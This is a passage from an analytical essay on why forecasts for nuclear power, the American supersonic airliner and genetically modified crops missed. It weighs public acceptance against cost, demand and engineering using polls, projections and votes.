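West Germany also had determined protesters, who in 1975 occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl. The reactor was never built. But the country's forecasts of reactor construction failed for much the same reasons as the American ones. In 1974 the government planned for at least 45 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1985, and Germany never had much more than half of that. Utilities ordered their last reactors in the early 1980s, about twenty years before any law stopped them from ordering more.

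That law came from a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens that entered the federal government in 1998, after an election in which the Greens won under 7 per cent of the vote. The coalition negotiated a nuclear exit with the utilities in 2000 and passed the law in 2002. It banned new plants and limited each existing one to the electricity it would generate in about 32 years of operation. In 2010 Angela Merkel's conservative-led government extended the plants' lifetimes by 12 years on average.

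In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Within days Merkel's government took the seven oldest reactors off the grid. Later that month the Greens won control of Baden-Württemberg, a state that conservatives had governed for almost six decades. In June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to end nuclear power by 2022. After Russia cut gas supplies to Germany, the government kept the last three reactors running a few months past that deadline, and they closed on 15 April 2023.

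Cost explains little of this. The utilities had built the reactors long before, and the state later agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion in compensation. E.ON did, though, shut its Grafenrheinfeld reactor in 2015, six months before the legal deadline, because it was no longer profitable.

New information is a more serious alternative explanation, since Fukushima showed that a rich country with good engineers could lose control of a reactor. Merkel's ethics commission, which recommended the exit, wrote that the accident had not changed the risks of nuclear energy but had changed how people perceived them. Americans received the same news, yet more of them supported than opposed nuclear energy from 2004 through 2015, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*, so the accident can't be the whole explanation. Germany already had a large anti-nuclear movement,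 a party that had grown out of it, and an exit law that parliament had weakened only months before the accident.

The German public later changed its mind too. In an April 2023 poll for the broadcaster ARD, 59 per cent of respondents called the closure of the reactors a mistake, but it went ahead that week.

### Sweden and Italy

Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after Three Mile Island. All three options on the ballot called for an eventual end to nuclear power, and parliament set 2010 as the date. But the number of operating reactors rose from six in 1979 to twelve by 1985, and ten were still running when the deadline passed. Italians voted on nuclear power in November 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country closed its last reactors by 1990. In 2011, three months after Fukushima, 94 per cent of Italians who voted rejected a plan to return to nuclear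 power.

One reason for the difference may be that voters lose less by rejecting a technology before they depend on it. *Nuclear Power Development*, a 1980 IAEA article by Krymm and Charpentier, reports that reactors supplied 22 per cent of Sweden's electricity and 2 per cent of Italy's in 1977–78.

### France, where the state kept building

In 1973 official forecasters expected France to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000. Based on that forecast, Pierre Messmer's government launched a huge reactor programme, which the state utility EDF carried out without a referendum. After years of protests, a new president gave up a planned site at Plogoff in Brittany in 1981. But EDF abandoned no reactor orders, according to *Nuclear Power: the great illusion*, a critical report from the French association Global Chance, while American utilities cancelled more than a hundred.

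| France in 2000 | Official projection | Reached | Reached ÷ projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand (TWh) | 750 | about 430 | 0.57 |
| Nuclear capacity (GW) | 158 | 63.8 | 0.40 |

The forecasters had assumed that electricity demand would keep doubling about every ten years. By the late 1970s it plainly wasn't. They lowered their range for 2000 to between 530 and 700 terawatt-hours, but even the low end was too high, and they still projected 158 gigawatts. This was ordinary assumption drag, and the outdated assumption was about electricity use rather than the public.

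About 40 of the 158 gigawatts were to be fast breeders, reactors that make more fuel than they burn. France built one large breeder, Superphénix, which ran badly, and the government decided in 1997 to close it. Without the breeders, the projection falls to about 118 gigawatts. Scaling that down for the demand that didn't appear gives:

118 × 430/700 ≈ 72, or 118 × 430/530 ≈ 96

The actual figure was 64 gigawatts. Slow demand and one failed technology therefore explain most of the forecast's error, and perhaps nearly all of it. Even this was more than the country needed, and the surplus had almost stopped new orders by 1985.

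France reached only two-fifths of the official projection, even though its government wanted reactors and its utility dropped none of its orders. Anyone estimating how much of a missed nuclear forecast was due to public rejection should first subtract an error of roughly this size. This adjustment is imprecise because the French projection dates from the late 1970s, when American forecasters had already cut theirs.

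The world forecasts failed by more. *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* (Goodman and Krymm, 1975) gave the IAEA's most likely figure for 2000 as 3,600 gigawatts and its maximum as 5,300. The world had about 360 gigawatts in 2002 (Bodanski, 2004), a tenth of the most likely figure. Goodman and Krymm listed public attitudes among the constraints on growth, along with licensing and governments' commitment, but said that several of these could not yet be quantified. For their maximum case they assumed that every obstacle peculiar to nuclear power would vanish within ten years. They named France as a country likely to meet that condition, and it came about as close as any country did.

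By 1980 the IAEA had cut the figure to between 1,030 and 1,650 gigawatts. Krymm and Charpentier blamed the public for the fall in reactor orders worldwide, from 52 in 1974 to nine in 1978. They reasoned that nuclear power was cheaper than oil and usually competitive with coal, so the cause must be "human and political factors" rather than economics. As evidence they mentioned a plant, evidently Zwentendorf, that its owners had built and paid for but could not open. But they compared the cost of a new reactor with the cost of a new coal or oil plant, and a utility with spare capacity doesn't need any of the three. The Austrian vote against Zwentendorf accounts for 0.7 of the more than 3,000 gigawatts by which the world total fell short of the 1975 forecast.

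### American opinion since 1994

In 1994, when Gallup first asked Americans whether they favoured using nuclear energy for electricity, 57 per cent did and 37 per cent were opposed. The answers have moved up and down since:

| Year | Gallup's favour/oppose question |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 57% in favour |
| 2001 | Evenly divided |
| 2010 | 62% in favour, the highest so far |
| 2016 | Majority opposed, the only time |
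| 2019 and 2022 | Divided |
| 2023 | 55% in favour |
| 2025 | 61% in favour, 35% opposed |

In March 2026 Gallup asked a different question, so the result can't be added to the table. It found that 46 per cent wanted the United States to put more emphasis on nuclear power, up from 39 per cent in 2021 and the highest share to date. More people wanted greater emphasis on solar (66 per cent) and wind (55 per cent). *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (Gallup, 2026) also reports that 53 per cent opposed a nuclear plant in their own area and 45 per cent favoured one. That 8-point lead for opponents is down from leads of 13 to 29 points in five polls between 2001 and 2007.

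How people define "your area" affects their answers. In the *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026), 70 per cent of respondents said it would be acceptable to add a small reactor next to the nearest existing nuclear plant. Overall, 77 per cent favoured nuclear energy, far above Gallup's figure. Bisconti's firm has long polled for the nuclear industry, and its question described nuclear energy as "one of the ways" to provide electricity, which is easy to agree with.

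Bisconti's more useful finding is that most people hold these opinions weakly. Only 30 per cent were strongly in favour and 5 per cent strongly opposed. In the previous year's survey, strong support rose from 29 to 44 per cent after respondents saw a single graph comparing how much of the time different power plants run. A change caused by one graph is a change in attitudes, not in values.

Concern about energy may explain part of the rise in support. Bisconti found that 44 per cent of people who call energy a very serious problem strongly favour nuclear power, against 20 per cent of everyone else. Gallup noted that opposition peaked in 2016, when gas was cheap, and suggested that inflation since 2021 may have helped support recover. If so, the revival reflects a change in priorities and could reverse when energy bills fall. But the share of Americans who worried a great deal about the price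 and supply of energy fell from 47 per cent in 2022 to 35 per cent in 2025, while support for nuclear energy kept rising. Something else must also have raised support. Climate change, the electricity needs of AI and a change of political fashion are all possible causes, but none of these polls can separate their effects.

### Laws repealed, reactors not yet built

Government policy has shifted further than the polls. Belgium's parliament voted in May 2025 to repeal a 2003 law that had banned new reactors and limited existing ones to forty years. At the start of 2024, Sweden dropped its cap of ten reactors and the rule confining them to existing sites. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's international trade body, cites both countries in its *Assessment of readiness and progress towards national targets for nuclear capacity* (2026) as examples of how fast policy can turn in favour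 of nuclear power.

As of September 2026, however, both countries still had to find owners, sites and financing for new plants. Belgium still shut two reactors under the old timetable later in 2025, after the repeal. Italy's government wants to return to nuclear power, but the country still formally prohibits it. Germany has not reversed its exit. The trade body also expects Spain to close reactors as a matter of policy.

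Lawmakers can repeal a ban on nuclear power quickly, but building a reactor takes a supplier as well as a permit. The Loop's *Nuclear legitimacy is back, but geopolitical fragmentation limits deployment* notes that most Western governments now refuse to depend on Russian reactor builders and may refuse Chinese ones. This is also a loss of acceptance, though of the supplier rather than the technology.

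### Projections for 2050

Forecasters have raised their expectations along with the politicians. The IAEA (2020) projected between 363 and 715 gigawatts of nuclear capacity worldwide in 2050. It has raised its projections every year since, and the newest range is 641 to 1,045 gigawatts, according to Hunt's *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060* (2026). (SMRs are small modular reactors, of up to 300 megawatts each.) The low figure has risen by 77 per cent in six years, while actual capacity has hardly changed and was 377 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The World Nuclear Association, a trade body, gets a higher figure of 1,467 gigawatts in *Global outlook for nuclear capacity goals* (2026) by adding up governments' stated goals.

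Past projections give reasons for doubt. Böse, Wimmers and colleagues (2026), in *The "Nuclear Energy Paradox"*, compiled long-term projections from international agencies and from the models that climate scientists use, and found that forecasters have repeatedly projected strong nuclear growth since the 1970s while the industry has repeatedly fallen short. They attributed this pattern to "nuclear imaginaries", shared visions of how the technology will develop, such as an economy fuelled by plutonium or factories turning out small reactors. Modellers build these visions into their assumptions, for example as large future cost reductions. An overlapping team, von Hirschhausen, Steigerwald and colleagues (2023), in *Energy and Climate Scenarios Paradoxically Assume Considerable Nuclear Energy Growth*, also cited the industry's interest in its own survival and its ties to the military, and neither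 paper's explanation depends on a change in public opinion.

The pattern has exceptions. In 2000 the International Energy Agency, which advises mainly rich countries on energy policy, projected 323 gigawatts of nuclear capacity for 2020. The actual figure was 415, according to World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*. The association is a trade body, and its own forecast from 2000 came within 1 per cent. Both exceptions are real, though the association has an obvious reason to mention them.

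| Forecaster and date | Year forecast | Low or central (GW) | High (GW) | Outcome (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, 1975 | 2000 | 3,600 | 5,300 | about 360 |
| IAEA, 1980 | 2000 | 1,030 | 1,650 | about 360 |
| International Energy Agency, 2000 | 2020 | 323 | | 415 |
| IAEA, 2020 | 2050 | 363 | 715 | |
| IAEA, 2025 | 2050 | 561 | 992 | |
| IAEA, 2026 | 2050 | 641 | 1,045 | |

The forecasts in the table were most optimistic just after reactor orders boomed, and too pessimistic in 2000, after two slow decades. Forecasts now seem to be following policy in the same way. The low case in the IAEA's *Energy, Electricity and Nuclear Power Estimates for the Period up to 2050* (2025) assumes that current trends continue and that governments make few further changes to laws and policies. That case rose as governments became friendlier to nuclear power. It is a cautious estimate of how much will be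 built under today's laws, which are unusually favourable.

The IAEA says its range is not meant as a prediction and doesn't cover every possible future. Its list of what the high case would need includes finance, grids, supply chains, trained workers and supportive national policies, but not public acceptance. Public acceptance is also missing from the four criteria that the World Nuclear Association, a trade body, uses to judge whether countries can meet their targets. The association recognises that political support can change, since it blames weaker support earlier this decade for delays in South Korea. Its first recommendation to governments, in *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026), is to "establish durable policy." Both organisations in effect assume that today's approval will last, and neither gives a figure for what happens if it doesn't.

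This may be the smaller risk for new construction. The IAEA's 2025 high case required 26 gigawatts of new capacity a year, compared with an average of 5.9 over the previous five years, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA increases nuclear growth projections*. In the trade body's total, 548 gigawatts are not tied to any identified project. Demand could also fall short of forecasts again. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, expects electrification and AI data centres to drive growth, as Lederer reported in *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says* (2026), but data centres have also begun to face local opposition.

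Existing reactors are more vulnerable to a change in public opinion. The World Nuclear Association counts on 230 gigawatts in 2050 from reactors that will then be 60 to 80 years old. Regulators have to keep approving such plants, and Germany closed much younger ones within weeks of the Fukushima accident in Japan. New plants must stay acceptable for even longer. A reactor ordered today would probably open in the late 2030s and might run into the next century. Americans went from record support for nuclear energy to majority opposition between 2010 and 2016.

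## Supersonic airliners and the sonic boom

The Atomic Energy Commission forecast about a thousand reactors without asking whether people might refuse them. The officials who planned an American supersonic airliner had to ask, because an aircraft flying faster than sound makes a bang that people hear along its whole route. They estimated how loud a bang the public would tolerate, and they kept expecting people to adapt even after a test on a city had given them reasons for doubt. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which was in charge, forecast that airlines would buy 500 of the aircraft by 1990. Congress cut off the money in 1971, before any had flown.

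### The boom and its measure

An aircraft pushes air aside as it flies, and the disturbance spreads at the speed of sound. If the aircraft flies faster than that, the disturbances can't get ahead of it and pile up into shock waves, thin fronts where the air pressure jumps almost instantly. On the way down these merge into two, one from the nose and one from the tail, and people on the ground hear one or two cracks like nearby thunder. The aircraft trails the shock waves for as long as it flies faster than sound, as a motorboat trails its wake, so everyone in a strip tens of miles wide hears the boom as it passes. Many people mistakenly think the boom happens only once, when a pilot "breaks the sound barrier".

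Engineers measure a boom by its overpressure, the sudden rise above normal air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Normal pressure at sea level is about 2,116 psf, so a boom of 1 psf raises it by only about 0.05 per cent. People hear the boom because the pressure rises so suddenly.

In the 1968 FAA pamphlet *The Supersonic Transport – The Sonic Boom and You*, Powers and Power explained what makes a boom stronger or weaker. A boom fades with roughly the three-quarter power of distance, so an aircraft at 60,000 feet makes a boom about 40 per cent weaker than it would at 30,000 feet (0.5^0.75 ≈ 0.59). A heavier aircraft makes a stronger boom because its wings must push down harder on the air. Once an aircraft is flying fast enough to make a boom, its speed has little effect on the boom's strength.

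Airlines and people on the ground wanted different aircraft, because a heavier supersonic airliner carries more passengers and earns more money but makes a louder boom. Changing the aircraft's shape could not easily solve the problem, since the design with the weakest boom had too much drag to cruise economically.

### Five hundred aircraft

President John F. Kennedy announced the U.S. supersonic transport project in June 1963, just after Pan American World Airways took options on Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France were developing together. The government first offered to pay 75 per cent of the development cost. It raised its share to 90 per cent after manufacturers objected to the risk, according to *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971* (Bugos, 1976). The government planned to recover its money through royalties by the time Boeing, which won the contract,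 had delivered 300 aircraft.

A forecast below 300 would therefore have meant a loss for taxpayers. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* (1980), the original estimates were only 25 to 125 aircraft. Studies commissioned by the FAA raised the figure to 500 and eventually to more than 800, an increase the office attributed partly to wishful thinking.

*The Supersonic Transport* (Chatham and Huddle, 1971), a Library of Congress study, compared the later forecasts for 1990. The FAA expected 500 aircraft, Boeing 515, and the consultants Charles River Associates 805. Boeing assumed that air traffic would grow sixfold in the 22 years from 1968, or about 8.5 per cent a year, and that passengers would pay no more than the economy fares of the time.

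Chatham and Huddle reported that all these studies ruled out booms over populated land. But *The Supersonic Transport*, a separate and much more critical case history, reports that the FAA continued to base many of its market assessments on overland flight. Both accounts can be right if the main forecast excluded overland routes and other FAA analyses included them. Powers and Power, for example, mentioned a potential market of up to 1,200 aircraft and looked forward to lighter "domestic" models with weaker booms.

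The overland routes mattered, but not enough to explain the whole miss. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that keeping supersonic flights over water removed about a third of the trips behind the original market estimates. If 500 aircraft represented the remaining two-thirds, the full market would have been about 750:

500 ÷ ⅔ = 750

By this rough estimate, the public's refusal to accept sonic booms over land removed about 250 aircraft from the forecast. The other 500 were still expected to sell. The true effect was probably larger, because trips don't convert exactly into aircraft and a shorter production run would have made each one more expensive.

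### The Oklahoma City test

Kennedy's proposal to Congress included a scale of expected public reactions to the boom. The scale listed 1 pound per square foot (psf) as "acceptable", 1.5 psf as likely to cause some scattered reaction, and 2 psf as likely to cause a probable reaction, particularly at night. The proposal limited the aircraft to 1.5 psf when cruising and 2 psf when accelerating, in the hope that people would tolerate those booms.

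In 1964 the FAA tested public tolerance of sonic booms over Oklahoma City, which had about 300,000 residents. Fighter aircraft produced eight booms a day for five months, 1,253 in all, at an average of 1.3 pounds per square foot. At the end, 73 per cent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with such booms. More than 15,000 people, about 5 per cent of residents, had complained. Almost 5,000 filed claims for broken glass and plaster, and the government paid $218,000.

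Officials could take some comfort from these results, since most people thought they could adapt and instruments in 11 test houses recorded no significant damage. But 73 per cent is a poor result for something that people cannot opt out of. People under an airliner's flight path hear it whether or not they buy a ticket, and can stop it only through politics. The poll also recorded what residents said they could learn to live with, which is different from agreeing to the noise, and they knew they were taking part in a test. The fighters were also much smaller than the planned airliner, as Powers and Power acknowledged.

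They nevertheless wrote that people tend to get used to the boom and accept it as they do a car's backfire. General Jewell Maxwell, who directed the project, said in 1968 that the public would "come to accept the sonic boom" as it had accepted the unpleasant side effects of earlier transport. This expectation had some basis, since people had got used to railways and road traffic. But in 1964, after five months of test booms in Oklahoma City, more than a quarter of those polled did not think they could adapt. This is assumption drag as Ascher defined it, because the FAA's own test had already produced contrary evidence.

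The FAA also had incentives to believe that people would get used to sonic booms. It was promoting the aircraft and would later have to certify it as fit to fly, a conflict of interest that lasted until 1970, when the government moved the project to a separate office. The aircraft would have been easier to sell if it could fly at full speed between New York and Los Angeles.

### A heavier aircraft

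Kennedy had asked for an aircraft of 350,000 pounds. Boeing won the contract at the end of 1966 with a design whose wings swung back for fast flight. By the time of the FAA's pamphlet, the design had grown to 670,000 pounds. The swinging wings needed 25 tons of extra machinery, which cut the aircraft's range, so Boeing abandoned them in October 1968. The fixed-wing replacement weighed 750,000 pounds, as much as a Boeing 747.

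The aircraft had already gained 320,000 of its 400,000 extra pounds before the 1968 redesign, which people often blame for the louder boom. Bugos estimates that the redesign made the boom about 40 per cent stronger. In October 1966, an unnamed official told the New York Times that the government was "all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom".

| Overpressure (psf) | Reaction expected in Kennedy's proposal | Tests and designs |
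|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Acceptable | |
| 1.3 | | Oklahoma City test, average |
| 1.5 | Some scattered reaction | Kennedy's limit when cruising |
| 2.0 | Probable reaction, particularly at night | Kennedy's limit when accelerating; Boeing's final design when cruising |
| 2.5 | Significant reaction; like close thunder or an explosion | |
| 3.5 | Not considered | Boeing's final design when accelerating |

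In 1968 the FAA could build a small aircraft that would lose money, build a large one that would break Kennedy's limits, or cancel the project. It chose the large one, so the business case depended on either people tolerating a stronger boom than those tested over Oklahoma City or the aircraft flying only over the sea.

The same thing happened with airport noise. The FAA chose a General Electric engine over a quieter one from Pratt & Whitney. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had reviewed the project for President Nixon, told Congress that one supersonic airliner would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. His figures were 125 decibels for the new aircraft and 108 for a jumbo jet that met the noise rules. Decibels are logarithmic, so a gap of 17 means a ratio of 10^1.7, or about 50.

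### The campaign and the votes

William Shurcliff, who helped run an electron accelerator for Harvard and MIT, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom with the Harvard biologist John Edsall in March 1967. He ran it from home in the evenings, and it soon had about 4,000 members. Shurcliff's press releases appeared in an average of five newspapers a day, and he drew maps of the "bang zones" where people would hear regular booms. His paperback handbook sold more than 100,000 copies.

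Nixon ordered two reviews when he took office in 1969. One government panel found that a very high percentage of the people affected would consider the boom intolerable, and Garwin's group recommended ending the project. Nixon kept the project going, but his transport secretary promised that the aircraft would not fly at supersonic speed over the United States. Some officials may still have hoped to allow such flights. In August 1970 Nixon told schoolchildren on television that by 1980 they would fly from Washington to Los Angeles in an hour and a half, which would require supersonic speed.

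Congress approved the 1969 request by a lopsided vote. Then its support collapsed:

- In May 1970 the House approved the money by only 176 votes to 172.
- In December 1970 the Senate rejected it by 52 votes to 41.
- In March 1971 the House voted it down by 217 to 203, and the Senate refused by 51 to 46 to restore it.

The House tried to revive the project in May 1971, and the Senate ended it a week later. The government had spent about $1 billion on it.

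The overland boom had started the campaign, but it can't have been the main issue in these last votes, because the administration had already promised to keep supersonic flights off American land. The FAA had published a draft rule to do so in April 1970. New objections had taken the boom's place. In May 1970 Russell Train, who chaired the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, testified that 500 supersonic airliners could greatly increase the water vapour in the upper atmosphere. He warned that this might alter the climate and damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1980 that such fears had been overblown. Some legislators may therefore have voted against the aircraft because of new information, later largely discounted, rather than new values.

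Bugos lists four reasons for the Senate's refusal: possible harm to ozone and climate, noise, doubtful commercial prospects, and the use of public money to benefit a few travellers. For *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*, Bell (1974) sent questionnaires to nearly 400 members of Congress, especially those who had changed sides. He concluded that neither the economic nor the environmental arguments alone could have stopped the aircraft. Politicians have reasons to make their past votes sound carefully considered, but Bell checked their answers against reports from the time.

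### Why Congress changed its mind in 1970

The aircraft faced economic objections from the start. The Stanford Research Institute, whose market estimates Kennedy used in his proposal, found "no direct economic justification" for the programme in 1963, though the word "direct" left room for benefits such as exports and prestige. The RAND Corporation had reached the same conclusion a year earlier. By the time Boeing got its contract, the expected price per aircraft had risen from $10–15 million to $37 million. Congress still approved money by similar margins in 1967 and 1969, so bad economics alone can't explain why support for the aircraft collapsed in 1970.

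The country's priorities had changed in the meantime. According to the case history *The Supersonic Transport*, the project began when Americans worried about Soviet successes in space and wanted to lead in every technology. By the end of the 1960s, the Vietnam War had weakened their confidence in government, the economy was weak and the environment had become a national issue. The case history openly argues the critics' side, but its explanation fits the dates of the votes. It concludes that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money.

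Some people's values probably changed as well. A National Academy of Sciences committee wrote in 1969 that people who would once have welcomed the aircraft now questioned whether it was progress to cross the country while "vibrating millions of ears and windows in between". Bell describes Americans beginning to ask what any technology would do to society, not just a noisy aircraft, where they had once accepted a technology because it was possible.

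Residents of Oklahoma City complained about sonic booms in 1964, before the environmental movement became powerful. By 1970 they had gained allies who gave the same complaint more weight. Even so, the amendment to restore the airliner's funding would have passed in March 1971 if three senators had changed sides.

### What buyers did

Airlines reserved 122 places in the queue for the American aircraft, but these reservations were weak evidence of demand. For 112 of them, the airlines paid a refundable deposit of $200,000 each, about half of 1 per cent of the price. Under pressure from the FAA to show their faith in the project, they also put up $58.5 million at their own risk. When Congress cancelled the project, they asked for this money back and got it.

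In 1971 supporters tried to continue the work as a private venture, but could not interest enough airlines, manufacturers or banks to replace government funding. Campaigners had already approached 16 economists with otherwise opposing views, including Milton Friedman and John Kenneth Galbraith, and all but one favoured ending public funding.

The official figures for running costs were more hopeful. Chatham and Huddle reproduce estimates from the Department of Transportation, which was promoting the project, for a trip of 2,644 miles:

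| Cents per seat-mile | Direct cost | Indirect cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's supersonic airliner | 1.12 | 1.30 | 2.42 |
| Concorde | 1.54 | 1.25 | 2.79 |
| Boeing 747 | 0.93 | 1.40 | 2.33 |

On these numbers the American aircraft would have cost only 4 per cent more to run than a jumbo jet. But it would have burned about twice as much fuel per seat-mile, according to Laurence Moss, an engineer who helped organise the opposition. The estimate therefore depended on cheap fuel, and the 1973 oil crisis made fuel expensive.

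### Concorde

Britain and France kept building their own supersonic airliner, Concorde, throughout, which makes it the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. It carried passengers safely at twice the speed of sound from January 1976, and the routes that suited it best, from London and Paris to New York, lay almost entirely over the sea. Noise still caused trouble at American airports, and opponents kept it out of New York until late 1977.

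Once the noise dispute was settled, Concorde flew about 70 per cent full across the North Atlantic, and any airline could have bought one for that route. At one stage 16 airlines had ordered 74 aircraft, and sales forecasts over the years ranged from 100 to 500. The manufacturers built 16. British Airways and Air France, both state-owned, bought nine at $80 million each and received the other seven when production ended in 1979. The British and French governments had spent about $3.25 billion on development, at least 12 times the first estimates.

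The cost of each seat helps to explain why private airlines stayed away. The estimate of 2.79 cents in the table assumed 126 seats, but Concorde flew with about 100. If the direct cost of a flight stays the same, fewer passengers have to share it:

1.54 × 126/100 + 1.25 ≈ 3.19 cents

That is 37 per cent more than a 747, even at 1970 fuel prices. The department that produced these numbers had an interest in making Concorde look expensive, but the lack of buyers also suggests that it was.

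In terms of the product from the first section, acceptance on the Atlantic route rose from zero to nearly one when New York opened to Concorde, but deployment did not follow because the affordable share was too small. Noise mattered more elsewhere because it kept Concorde from selling supersonic flights across the United States. Those sales might have supported a longer production run, which would have spread the aircraft's costs. Concorde is an imperfect stand-in for Boeing's design, which was to carry about 300 passengers at a lower cost per seat. But Boeing's figure was a projection for an aircraft that nobody had built, and Concorde's own early cost estimates had proved too low.

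Changed priorities, reinforced by the noise and the ozone scare, explain why Congress stopped the American project when it did. Cost and fuel better explain why the 500 forecast aircraft were never built, since airlines would probably have bought few of them even if Congress had voted to continue.

Later forecasters remained hopeful about the market. In 1980 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that airlines might buy about 400 advanced supersonic aircraft between 1990 and 2010, if manufacturers could make one that was economically viable and environmentally acceptable. FlightGlobal reported that in the early 2000s the business-jet maker Gulfstream predicted a market for up to 400 aircraft of its own design. Nobody built either, and Concorde stopped flying in 2003.

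### From a speed limit to a noise limit

In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency limited speed rather than noise because nobody could yet monitor and control booms well enough, and because researchers had not found a level of boom that people would accept. A speed limit gives designers no incentive to make quieter aircraft. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argued in 2016 that the ban was restricting the market for new supersonic aircraft.

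The FAA now proposes to replace the ban with a limit of 0.11 psf at the ground. Operators would have to show, by measuring or modelling their booms, that they stay below it. The limit is about a twelfth of the average boom in Oklahoma City, a ninth of the level described as acceptable in Kennedy's proposal, and an eighteenth of what Boeing's final design would have produced when cruising.

Americans do not seem to have learned to tolerate sonic booms. If anything, their expectations about aircraft noise seem to have become stricter. Noise standards have tightened considerably since Concorde entered service, and airliners overall are about 75 per cent quieter than in the 1970s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supersonic Passenger Flights*. Neither fact measures opinion directly, but lawmakers have not been relaxing the rules. Maxwell expected people to adapt to the aircraft,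 but the 2026 proposal requires the reverse.

Engineering explains more of the change. The FAA cites better technology and flight techniques that stop a boom from reaching the ground. One technique uses the fact that sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air where airliners cruise. If an aircraft flies only slightly faster than sound, its shock waves bend upwards as they enter the warmer air and never reach the ground. Powers and Power mentioned this "cut off" speed in 1968, but engineers can now better predict and check where the boom will go on a particular day.

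Politics changed as well. The FAA is acting on a June 2025 executive order called "Leading the World in Supersonic Flight". Kennedy and Nixon also justified their supersonic airliner project as a way to lead the world, so that aim has persisted even though much else has changed.

The new limit doesn't solve the old economic problem. In still air, an aircraft using the cut-off technique can't fly much faster than the speed of sound at the ground, about 760 miles an hour. That is roughly a quarter faster than a 747, which flies at 600 miles an hour, whereas Boeing's supersonic design was meant to fly three times as fast as a 747. The FAA couldn't estimate what it would cost operators to control their booms, and the only savings it counted were about $2.4 million in paperwork.

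## Genetically modified crops in Europe and the Americas

Shoppers can avoid a food if they know what is in it, whereas people under a flight path can't avoid a sonic boom. Whether shoppers knew mattered a great deal for genetically modified crops. American farmers first planted these widely in 1996, and companies offered some of the same varieties to European farmers within two years. Farmers now plant modified seed in most soya, maize and cotton fields in the United States, Brazil and Argentina, but in almost no fields in the European Union. Because the seeds and the science were the same, comparing these regions is closer to a controlled comparison than comparing reactors in different countries, or Concorde with an aircraft that was never built.

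### What the first crops did

To make a genetically modified crop, scientists insert a gene, usually from another species, into a plant's DNA. Almost all the early genetically modified crops had one of two traits.

Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a herbicide that kills the weeds around them. Glyphosate, which the American company Monsanto sold as Roundup, blocks an enzyme that plants need to make certain amino acids. Monsanto gave soybeans a bacterial form of the enzyme that glyphosate doesn't block, so farmers could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Insect-resistant crops carry a gene from *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), a soil bacterium. Bt maize and Bt cotton make a protein that destroys the gut of certain caterpillars but doesn't harm people.

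*Global Review of Commercialized Transgenic Crops* (James, 1998) collected the early results. American farmers who planted Bt maize in 1997 harvested about 7 per cent more and earned an extra $42 a hectare. In 1996, 70 per cent of American Bt cotton needed no insecticide against the pests it targeted. Chinese farmers who switched to Bt cotton cut their spraying from 15 or 20 rounds to one or two.

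James chaired the International Service for the Acquisition of Agri-biotech Applications (ISAAA), which promotes these crops and has received money from seed companies. But farmers' purchases support his account. Bt maize covered 1 per cent of American maize land in 1996, 9 per cent in 1997 and 22 per cent in 1998. In Argentina, herbicide-tolerant varieties covered more than 60 per cent of the soya area by their third season.

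Insects can evolve resistance to Bt, so regulators required farmers to plant some ordinary crop nearby as a refuge. The rare insect that survives Bt will then probably mate with a susceptible one from the refuge, and their offspring will die if they eat the Bt crop. In December 1998, Canada set the minimum refuge for maize at 20 per cent. Some insects and many weeds have since become resistant, so the technology has worked less well than its sellers hoped. It still works well enough that most farmers who can legally buy the seed do.

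These gains went to growers and seed companies. A bottle of oil from modified soybeans tasted the same as any other.

### Forecasts of a boom

James reported that worldwide sales of genetically modified crops had risen from $75 million in 1995 to at least $1.2 billion in 1998. He projected $3 billion for 2000, $6 billion for 2005 and $20 billion for 2010. He had made the same projections in the previous year's report, although several European governments had since restricted the crops. He expected public acceptance to remain a dominant issue in Europe but blamed much of the concern on a lack of understanding.

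In 2006 James made another set of forecasts, for 2015, which he called conservative, according to FoodNavigator's *Ten years later* (2006). ISAAA's *Global Status of Commercialized Biotech/GM Crops in 2017* (2017) gives figures for two years after his target date, and ISAAA's later reports also estimate the size of the market.

| James's forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in 2005 | $6 billion | about $5.3 billion |
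| Sales in 2010 | $20 billion | about $11 billion |
| Area in 2015 | 500 million acres | 469 million acres in 2017 |
| Farmers in 2015 | 20 million | up to 17 million in 2017 |
| Countries in 2015 | about 40, up from 21 in 2005 | 24 in 2017 |

James was nearly right about the area, but his forecast for the number of countries was far too high. He expected about 19 more countries to start growing genetically modified crops in ten years, and after twelve the net gain was three. The extra land came mostly from countries that already grew the crops, where farmers could decide for themselves whether to buy them, while in a new country the government had to approve them first.

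The sales forecast for 2010 failed at least partly for a different reason. James expected companies to move from traits that help farmers to crops with "quality" traits, such as better nutrition, which would sell at higher prices. Such crops have never occupied much land. Companies may have found them too hard to develop, or may have doubted that anyone would buy a food advertised as genetically modified, and the sales figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

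His 1998 report also estimated how much land could benefit from the traits already on sale. The last column of the table below comes from *世界の遺伝子組換え農作物栽培状況（2025年）*, a summary by Japan's agriculture ministry (MAFF).

| Crop | Could benefit, 1998 estimate (million hectares) | Planted in 2025 (million hectares) |
|---|---|---|
| Soya | 30 | 106.2 |
| Maize | up to 109 | 74.7 |
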